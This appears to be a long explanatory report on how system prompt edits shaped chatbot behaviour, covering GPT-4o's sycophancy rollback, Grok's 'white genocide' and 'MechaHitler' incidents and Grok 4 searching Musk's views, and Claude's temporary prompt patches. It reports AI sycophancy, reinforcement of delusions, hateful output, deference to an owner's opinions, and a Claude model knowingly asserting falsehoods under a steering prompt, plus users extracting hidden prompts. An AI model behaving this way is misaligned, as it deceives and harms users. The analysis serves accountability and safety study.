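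OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings in training. It said these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its commitments also concern model launches and don't specifically address prompt edits. OpenAI made its Sunday night edit in a hurry and did not say what tests, if any, it had run on the new text first.

Sycophancy tests can mislead a developer. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what such tests would have shown even if the company had run them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) later gave one reason for the question. It found that models which defer less to users also tend to revise an answer less often when they have good reason to. Among open-weight models, the correlation between the two tendencies was 0.90. A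 developer who looks only at the sycophancy score could therefore mistake a stubborn model for an honest one, so a regression test needs questions where the user is right as well as ones where the user is wrong.

### ChatGPT after the rollback

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for most of the following nine months, and an outside audit found that it was still much more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), used 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis or pseudoscience. After each opening, another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. The audit ran each opening with both models, through both the ChatGPT website and the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

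Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much severity-weighted harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was only slightly better on the helpful behaviors. It remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

The audit also compared GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and through the API. Through the API, it showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior and referred users to outside help about one-fortieth as often. Kirgis and colleagues assumed, from OpenAI's documentation, that both used the same underlying model. If so, something ChatGPT added, such as its system prompt or filters, was suppressing a tendency still present in the weights. But GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website than through the API, so ChatGPT's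 additions did not always help.

The audit is a limited test of the April fix. It did not include the withdrawn version, so it can't show how much the rollback helped. The two graders' overall scores correlated only moderately (0.52). One API model's behavior also reversed completely between tests two months apart, so a result for a named model may not hold for long.

The anti-flattery text may not have lasted either. *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026) contains a version dated September 27, 2025, which has a rule against reproducing song lyrics in the place where the May prompt had "Engage warmly yet honestly". OpenAI may have moved the instruction, or removed it once it was no longer needed.

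By then OpenAI had tried to withdraw GPT-4o completely, removing it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Many users found GPT-4o more likable than the new model, whereas the complaints that led OpenAI to restore an older model in April were that the new one was too agreeable. In October Altman promised a ChatGPT that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", according to Keegan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*.

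OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a newer one. By January, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the center of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. Developers could still use it through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

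Newer models are also sycophantic, to varying degrees. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. It also found a slight rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

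## Grok, February and May 2025: prompt edits made without review

OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt to reduce a fault that came from training. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to undo an edit to Grok's prompt that had itself caused a fault. Both times, the company said someone had made the edit without approval.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, runs on its own website and inside the social network X, which xAI had bought by May 2025. On X, users can mention the chatbot in a post and it answers with a public reply, so a bad prompt edit there quickly becomes visible to many people.

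### February: a patch and an unapproved edit

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February. Within days, users found that it named Donald Trump when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The Verge asked about influence over public discourse and technology instead, and Grok named Musk, according to Deccan Herald (2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure". As The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported, xAI added a prompt line to stop Grok commenting on such cases and promised a permanent fix once it knew the cause. Grok then began answering, "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice."

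This was an ordinary prompt patch. xAI acknowledged it and presented it as temporary, and it affected only one kind of question.

The unapproved edit became public on the weekend of February 22 and 23. According to Al-Sibai's *Get Grokked*, a user asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions. One line read, "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots and noted that the line was in the part of the prompt about search results (Latin Times, 2025).

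Babuschkin quickly confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that he said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. He described the employee as a newcomer from OpenAI who hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. According to The Decoder, xAI's review before a larger update had missed the change.

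Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should" because users could see Grok's prompt. But they could see it only by getting the chatbot to print it, and The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to do so. Babuschkin said the instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. Users found the line only after it had gone live.

### May 14: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

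On May 13, Musk shared a post claiming that each white cross along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses represented farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the next day, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X.

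Grok then began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* listed examples about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on farmers.

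According to most accounts, this went on for several hours on Wednesday, May 14. xAI said when the edit was made but not when it restored the old prompt. Newsday reported that the fixes were also made on Wednesday, so the edit was live for less than 21 hours. Restoring the old prompt corrected new replies but did not affect those already on X. Someone deleted many of those, so outsiders cannot count how many there were.

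xAI explained the incident late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It did not name the person responsible or publish the text of the edit. Nor did it say how one person had such access or why nobody noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observed. Gizmodo speculated that Musk was behind the change but acknowledged that it had no proof.

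### How one instruction spread to every topic

The only available text of the edit is Grok's own output. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got the chatbot to print what it presented as the new instruction, and AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes the result. The printed text required Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this in its responses, "even if the query is unrelated".

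Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned that chatbots invent such things and that Grok especially should not be trusted here. Grok also contradicted itself that day. It told some users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real, but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. Still, the printed text fits both the replies and xAI's description of the edit.

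The software sends the system prompt with every message, so Grok would have read this instruction before a question about baseball just as it did before one about South Africa. Let q be the share of messages that concern South African politics, a the chance that a reply to one of them brings up "white genocide", and b the chance that a reply to any other message does. The share of all replies that bring it up is then

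qa + (1 − q)b

Normally b, the share of unrelated messages to which Grok responds by bringing up South African politics, is close to zero. As an invented example, suppose that one message in a thousand concerns the topic, that Grok always brings it up when it is relevant, and that the edit raises b to 10%. Out of a million messages, Grok would then bring up the topic in 1,000 replies where it was relevant and 99,900 where it was not. Because nearly all messages are about something else, even a fairly small b means that most replies mentioning the topic do so where it is irrelevant.

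Chatbot answers usually vary, but these replies were so similar that Golbeck thought someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If Tufekci's text is accurate, though, Grok was following the instruction as written. A condition such as "if the user asks about South Africa" would have kept b low. Similarly, the death-penalty patch mattered only when someone raised that subject.

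Complaints from users did not stop this either, because the instruction remained in Grok's prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described exchanges in which users complained that an answer was off topic, and Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

The edit may have had another side effect. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. According to The Decoder, this might have come from the reported instruction's call for skepticism toward "mainstream narratives", which Grok could have applied to history in general. This is uncertain because xAI had apparently restored the old prompt the day before. The ordinary prompt may also have contributed, since the instructions xAI published that Thursday included the line "You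 do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." By May 21, Grok was answering questions about both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

### xAI's three promises

In its May 15 statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review "every prompt change". It also promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. The researcher Renée DiResta wrote that publishing the prompts could be a positive step or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

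xAI did publish prompts that week, and it kept adding to them for a while. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited xAI with regular releases in November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the collection covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and text that xAI added to requests made through its API. The institute found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so for a time xAI did better than most of its larger competitors.

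xAI updated its published system prompts by hand, so they could differ from the live ones simply because somebody forgot to update them. In July 2025, Willison called this process inadequate in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

The updates then seem to have stopped. Around the end of May 2026, a snapshot of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party page that tracks the collection, showed the last change as six months old. Because Grok changes so often, xAI probably kept editing its prompts but stopped publishing the changes. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

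xAI did release another prompt in July 2026, when it published the code of Grok Build, its coding agent. As Willison (2026) noted, the code arrived as a single upload with no history. Users can read the agent's instructions as they stood that month but can't see how they changed, which was the point of the 2025 promise.

The promise about review is harder to verify from outside because xAI's statement did not describe the new checks. In July 2025, less than two months later, faulty instructions that led Grok to post antisemitic replies were active for 16 hours, according to xAI's account as reported by KEYT. Either xAI did not review those instructions, or its review failed to stop them.

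Those 16 hours also count against xAI's promise of monitoring, which was meant to let it "respond faster". The July fault lasted at least as long as the one in May, which reporters said lasted "several hours". In March 2026 X was again urgently investigating racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The entry does not make clear whether xAI's monitors or outsiders noticed the posts first.

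The Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026) was more critical. Using evidence up to June 3, it gave xAI an F, moved it from fourth place to seventh and found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". The index mostly concerns larger risks than offensive posts, and because xAI did not return the institute's survey, the reviewers relied on public material. xAI may have monitors it has never described, but it has given outsiders little reason to assume so.

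### Who can change the prompt

Prompt edits appeal to developers because they are fast, but that speed also lets one person change a public product within minutes. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly, without regard for other effects, would edit the system prompt. Training a political view into a model would take weeks and involve more people, any of whom might object. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) argued in *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that tools meant to make AI safer can also make it more dangerous.

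xAI's explanations describe two different failures of review. In February the reviewers overlooked a line, and in May somebody went around them. Software that refuses to deploy a prompt until a second person approves it would prevent the May failure. It would not have helped in February, when the reviewers needed to look more carefully at a line buried in a larger update. Requiring approval also slows down urgent corrections, although a second person can read a one-line edit in a few minutes.

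Such approval offers little protection if the order comes from the top of the company. The investor Paul Graham worried about this, writing that Grok's behavior looked like the result of a recent patch. According to Newsday, he hoped it wasn't, because he didn't want popular AI systems "editorialized on the fly" by the people who control them.

Publishing the prompt is a better safeguard against that, because outsiders can object to an instruction no matter who ordered it. Publication matters most for narrow edits. People noticed the May edit because it put farm attacks into answers about baseball. The February line mainly affected answers on one subject, and users learned of it by reading the prompt. If the May edit had been limited to questions about South Africa, it could have stayed in place much longer.

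But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rely on existing laws that punish companies for lying to the public, backed by whistleblower protections. It also acknowledges that a company willing to take longer could train the bias into the model, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

Grok's answers may also have changed without an edit to its system prompt. On February 24, after xAI had removed the line about Musk and Trump, Grok still told Fortune that Musk "amplifies disinformation". By April 13, Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name either man as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control, though different search results could also have contributed. Babuschkin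 replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls.

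## Grok, July 2025: prompt edits that produced antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, less than two months after the "white genocide" replies, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had changed the bot's instructions twice in the previous two days. The first change, which xAI had published, encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, and many observers blamed it. xAI later blamed the second, a software update that had put old instructions back into the prompt.

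### The week of July 4

Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers for weeks. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media", although NPR noted in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the answer was correct. Musk also asked X users for politically incorrect facts to use in training. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included claims that exposure to secondhand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

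| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| July 6, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds lines to Grok's published prompt |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. | A software update starts adding old instructions to the X bot's prompt |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices the bad replies |
| July 8, 3:13 p.m. | xAI turns off the bot on X |
| July 9 | xAI releases Grok 4 |
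| July 12 | xAI's retrospective is public |
| July 15 | xAI announces prompt patches for Grok 4 |

On July 6, xAI added new instructions to Grok's system prompt, which are quoted in a repost of The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. xAI instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without repeating this to the user, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by the morning of July 8, users were blaming the new instructions for what they saw as a rightward tilt in Grok.

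An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in floods in Texas, and that day Grok responded to the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok also linked the Steinberg story to a woman in a screenshot who apparently had nothing to do with it. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot.

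xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday and deleted several of the posts, as CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* reported. The bot stopped giving text answers, produced only images for a while, and then stopped doing that too. So xAI had edited the prompt and shut down the product within a day, before it had published any explanation of the cause.

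### The instructions that xAI blamed

The page *Groks instructies* preserves xAI's full retrospective. According to xAI, an update to the software that prepares requests for the X bot contained old code that the company no longer intended to use. The code was active for 16 hours and added eleven instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model.

To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a prompt to measure its effect. It blamed three passages: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply, and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

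Only the first of these instructions looks risky by itself. The other two are ordinary advice for a social media bot, and the line about tone resembles the old ChatGPT instruction to match the user's vibe. On X, though, Grok could end up matching the tone of a thread full of hate speech. xAI said that the bot prioritized earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Its own hateful replies then became part of the thread and could influence later ones, much as Bing Chat's earlier replies had.

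xAI deleted the old instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to check that they no longer did so. This is a sensible regression test, but xAI published no figures from it or from the ablations. It's therefore unclear how much each line contributed, or whether the three were harmful only in combination. Removing one line at a time can also miss a line whose effect another line duplicates.

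That possibility matters because the July 6 edit had given the bot a second permission to be politically incorrect. The retrospective doesn't mention that edit. If the published line was still in place on the night of July 7, Grok had both permissions at once, and an experiment on the old instructions alone would not show what the newer line added. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* said Grok's posts had changed over "the last couple days", which would put the start of the change before the software update. But the phrase is imprecise, and the most extreme posts date from July 8.

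Engadget also found posts that mirroring doesn't easily explain. Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", unprompted, and brought up Cindy Steinberg in unrelated exchanges. One of the old instructions required Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post. Perhaps the model applied that instruction too broadly, but xAI did not list it among the causes.

### Wording missing from the published prompts

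When the retrospective came out, Willison searched the history of the prompts that xAI had promised in May to publish, but did not find the line about offending politically correct people. He had earlier guessed that the July 6 lines were the root of the problem, which was reasonable given the published text, but xAI blamed other lines.

The mismatch went beyond a late update to a file. Let s be the prompt that xAI published and d the old instructions that its software attached. Users of the X bot were getting replies from

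p_θ(y | s + d, x)

where the plus sign means that the software joined the two texts. Anyone reading the published file saw only s. Publishing that file automatically at every release, as Willison recommended, would not have revealed d either, if the software attached d after loading the file. To be a reliable record, the publication would have to contain the finished text that the model receives, after every piece of software has made its additions.

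The published history still let reporters date the July 6 edit to the minute. It also shows that part of the old text, the instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", had already appeared in the prompt that xAI published in May. The retrospective quotes its own instructions inconsistently, which matters because anyone trying to repeat the ablations would need the exact words. For instance, it puts "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, though its list of instructions doesn't contain that phrase.

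Grok also had prompts for particular characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was accidentally revealing them, including one that told the model to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. A user reading the main prompt would have no reason to expect this instruction.

### Grok 4 and a patch for a patch

xAI released Grok 4 the day after it had turned off the X bot. Within days, users found two new faults, both of which came from the model's habit of searching the web and X before answering.

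The first appeared when someone asked for Grok's surname. The model has none, so it ran a search, found the viral jokes about July 8, and sometimes answered with "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted many of the posts and the instructions it blamed for them, but other people's discussion of them remained online. In 2023, Bing Chat had similarly found a tweet about its own rules and reacted to it. A prompt fix cannot remove such material from the web, so a model with a search tool can still find it.

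The second fault was that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion on some subjects. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Other users saw the same behavior with abortion and immigration. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the model did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, and a question that began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" produced a longer answer from a wider range of sources.

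Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. Willison's explanation was that the model had identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his opinions as a guide to its own. xAI later gave a similar account, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. The behavior therefore came from the weights in combination with a search tool, and xAI seems to have known this. In a developer comment in the prompt on July 13, xAI described the behavior as undesirable and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

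In the meantime xAI patched the prompt, and Willison (2025) recorded the changes on July 15. xAI added a line requiring that responses "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed the model that when a user asked about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted," and added, "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases."

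xAI later added three words to the second instruction: "even when asked". The original wording left open what the model should do if a user explicitly requested a search. A user could have typed "search the web for your surname" and, if the model put that request above the general advice, received the old answer. xAI didn't explain the addition, but closing this gap is the likeliest reason for it.

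The addition also made the rule more likely to block legitimate requests. A user might have a good reason to ask Grok to look up news coverage of its behavior on July 8. The model's training data might not include the incident, so a search could be the only way to answer accurately. Because the request concerns Grok's behavior, the patched instruction, read literally, forbids that search and directs the model to distrust what it would find. xAI had written a rule broad enough to cover jokes about a surname, then removed the exception that would have let users find accurate reporting.

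Unlike the May instruction, both patches named the situations they applied to. But they also told the model to rely on its "own knowledge and values", which had led it to Musk's opinions in the first place. Blocking the search keeps the model from finding new information about those opinions, but it can still use anything it had learned about them in training.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8 but later included a version of it in Grok 4's prompt. A revised version, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the mid-July edit removed the permission to be politically incorrect, but according to a later *New York Times* analysis, it returned on July 15. The bot on X and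 the Grok app have separate prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

### Political answers under successive prompts

The *New York Times* analysis, published around the start of September 2025, is the best available measurement of how these edits affected Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. They asked the questions repeatedly, and Here & Now (2025) put the total at thousands of answers.

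This design is much better than comparing screenshots from X because the reporters could hold the question constant while changing s, and repeating the question averaged out some of the chance variation between replies. Ideally they would also have held the weights constant, but xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 partway through the period, and the published summaries don't specify which model answered under which prompt.

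By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, and only a few answers had not moved. These counts don't measure how far each answer moved.

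Some answers changed completely. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under its May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On July 8 it described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", but on July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates.

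Removing an instruction also had measurable effects. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reported that the first update after the antisemitic posts interrupted the rightward trend by moving Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. If that update mainly deleted the "politically incorrect" line, that one sentence was responsible for much of Grok's apparent politics.

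Still, the leftward movement on social issues suggests that xAI's edits did not simply move Grok along a single left-right scale. An instruction to distrust the media or be politically incorrect doesn't state a position on abortion, so the model has to infer what the instruction implies for each question, and the result depends on its training. An editor who wants a particular answer can write it into the prompt, but a general instruction will have effects that are hard to predict on subjects the editor wasn't thinking about.

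The *Times* also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused most of the political slant, but not that they were equally responsible for the praise of Hitler. The reporters used historical prompts, and if those were the published ones, the tests left out the old instructions that xAI blamed for the July 8 posts.

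### Whether the prompt caused the posts

xAI's own explanations shifted over the week. Its first statement on July 8, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), spoke of being able to "update the model". The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The retrospective then located the cause in software outside the model. It added that no other services using Grok models were affected, though this may only mean that xAI left them running while the X bot was off.

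The software developer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it was "very credulous" to blame a prompt update. He argued that a small prompt edit cannot push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the edit did unlock the behavior in Grok, he wrote, that would point to a much looser approach to safety at xAI.

The two views answer different questions. xAI's ablations compared the rate of antisemitic replies from a single model, Grok, with and without the added prompt text. Bicking's claim is about how a different model would behave under the same expanded prompt.

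Suppose, using invented numbers, that Grok and another model each give 1 antisemitic reply in 10,000 under the normal prompt, and that adding the old instructions raises Grok's rate to 200 in 10,000 and the other model's to 2. If an xAI engineer deleted the instructions, Grok's rate would fall 200-fold, and the engineer would correctly conclude that they caused the problem. But most of the harm would also depend on how xAI had trained Grok, because the same instructions only doubled the other model's rate.

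Nobody seems to have run the second comparison at the time, although xAI had published the eleven instructions and researchers could have given them to several models along with the same hateful threads. Bicking's claim about other models therefore rests on general experience. ChatGPT and Claude had not produced comparable posts, but this supports his claim only weakly, because their developers had probably never given them those instructions on a platform like X.

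Experts who spoke to reporters pointed to both Grok's training data and its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. This may explain why Grok could produce such posts, but not why it was easier to provoke, since nearly every large model is trained this way. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, gave an explanation more specific to xAI, which had trained Grok partly on posts from X. He also stressed how much a single sentence in a prompt can change a chatbot's answers.

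The unprompted version of Grok gave neutral answers, but it could still have been too easy to steer, because a model's default behavior is separate from its resistance to bad instructions. A model can be polite by default and stop being polite after a single sentence of instruction. Musk's diagnosis was that Grok was too compliant, a trait that a model gets largely from post-training. That diagnosis fits Bicking's objection better than it fits the retrospective.

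Outsiders had little information about how xAI had trained for this. Nolan (2025) reported on July 17 that the company had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. xAI said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details.

### Resistance to bad instructions in 2026 models

Anthropic does publish such measurements, and they show that resistance can get worse from one model to the next. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations with the same weights, includes results from a test called MASK. The test establishes what a model believes about a question, then uses the system prompt or the user's message to push the model to assert the opposite. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model does not contradict its own belief.

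On 904 such prompts, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that steered the model toward conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing or pyramids built by aliens. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write in support of them. In its reasoning, it recognized the claims as false but went along anyway, partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm".

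The result shows that a bad prompt can influence a newer and more capable model more than it influenced the model's predecessors. It doesn't suggest that Mythos 5.1 would have behaved like Grok, because writing that aliens built the pyramids is very different from praising Hitler. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported that another model in the same family, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6, even though it had improved on most measures of alignment.

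Developers can't simply train models to resist the system prompt, because prompt patches depend on the model obeying it. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Claude's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than without them. A developer therefore needs a model that follows a rule against hate speech but ignores an instruction that invites it. This is harder when the harmful instruction looks innocent, such as a request to reflect the tone of a post.

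## Claude's published prompts, 2024 to 2026: temporary rules and their removal

Anthropic often corrects Claude by editing its system prompt. Since August 2024 it has published dated copies of the prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see when an instruction was added and when it was removed. In the simplest case, Anthropic notices a fault, adds a line to the prompt, trains a later model that has the fault less often, and deletes the line. Some instructions followed that course, but Anthropic deleted and later restored others, and it kept some wording after it was out of date.

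Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic's archive of Claude's system prompts opened with prompts for three models, each dated July 12, 2024, and that Anthropic promised to add future changes. By September 2026, Willison found, Anthropic had split the archive into one page per model. He turns these pages into a version history that highlights every added and deleted word. He has an OpenAI model write the summaries because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize a prompt that may be influencing its opinions.

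Claude comes in several lines. Opus models are more capable than Sonnet models, and Fable, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, ranks above Opus. Each model has its own prompt, so a rule can appear in one model's prompt but not in another's on the same day.

### The ban on "Certainly"

The prompts of July 2024 included an instruction to reply without "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". Another sentence ruled out starting a reply with "Certainly" in any way.

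Askell said in the November 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview that this rule addressed a habit the model had picked up during training, of starting almost everything with "Certainly". Askell listed the other affirmations too because a model barred from one would switch to another. Naming the exact phrase and forbidding it also seemed to help, though Askell couldn't say why. Anthropic then trained the habit out of the model and removed the rule by the time of the interview, four months after the date on the prompt.

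This is the best evidence for the life cycle of a prompt patch, because it comes from someone who wrote the prompt and worked on the training. The reasoning behind the deletion can be put in numbers. Let u be the rate of the fault without the line and v the rate with it, both for the same weights. The line's benefit is

u − v

Askell hoped the line would reduce the behavior from 20 or 30% of replies to about 2%, which would be a benefit of roughly 23 percentage points. In an invented example, new training lowers the rate without the line to 3%, and adding the line could lower it only to 2%. The benefit is then one point, and the line still takes up space in every conversation. A developer can measure the benefit with an ablation, which compares the model's replies with and without the line, but has to repeat it for each new model because the rate without the line depends on the model's weights.

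### Letter counting and puzzles in Claude 3.7

In May 2025, Ásgeir Thor Johnson got Claude 3.7 to reveal its full system prompt, including parts that Anthropic does not publish. Drew Breunig, who writes about building software with AI, reviewed the text for O'Reilly and found many lines that looked like hotfixes.

Chatbots were notorious for miscounting the R's in words such as "raspberry", so Anthropic used the system prompt to instruct Claude to number each letter before giving a total. People also liked to change one detail of a classic logic puzzle, and the model would then answer the familiar version. Anthropic instructed Claude to quote every constraint from the user's message word for word before starting. Both instructions made the model write out an intermediate step that it tended to skip. Anthropic also instructed Claude to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems.

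Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month without these lines. Breunig asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic was "almost certainly" addressing the old faults through reinforcement learning in post-training.

Training is a likely explanation, but Breunig inferred it from the text and one kind of question. The strawberry question is so famous that a newer model may have learned the answer from online discussions. Breunig also didn't report trying an altered puzzle. And a model with better general reasoning might no longer need the instruction, even if Anthropic had never trained it on counting. In any of these cases, the instruction had probably become less useful, which would be reason enough to delete it.

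Breunig also wrote that Anthropic had removed all of the Claude 3.7 hotfixes, but one of them appeared in a later prompt. The Claude 3.7 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model's training data ended in October 2024. According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6 included the same statement. He explained that without it, the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned about his false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the statement in April with Opus 4.7, whose knowledge extended to January 2026.

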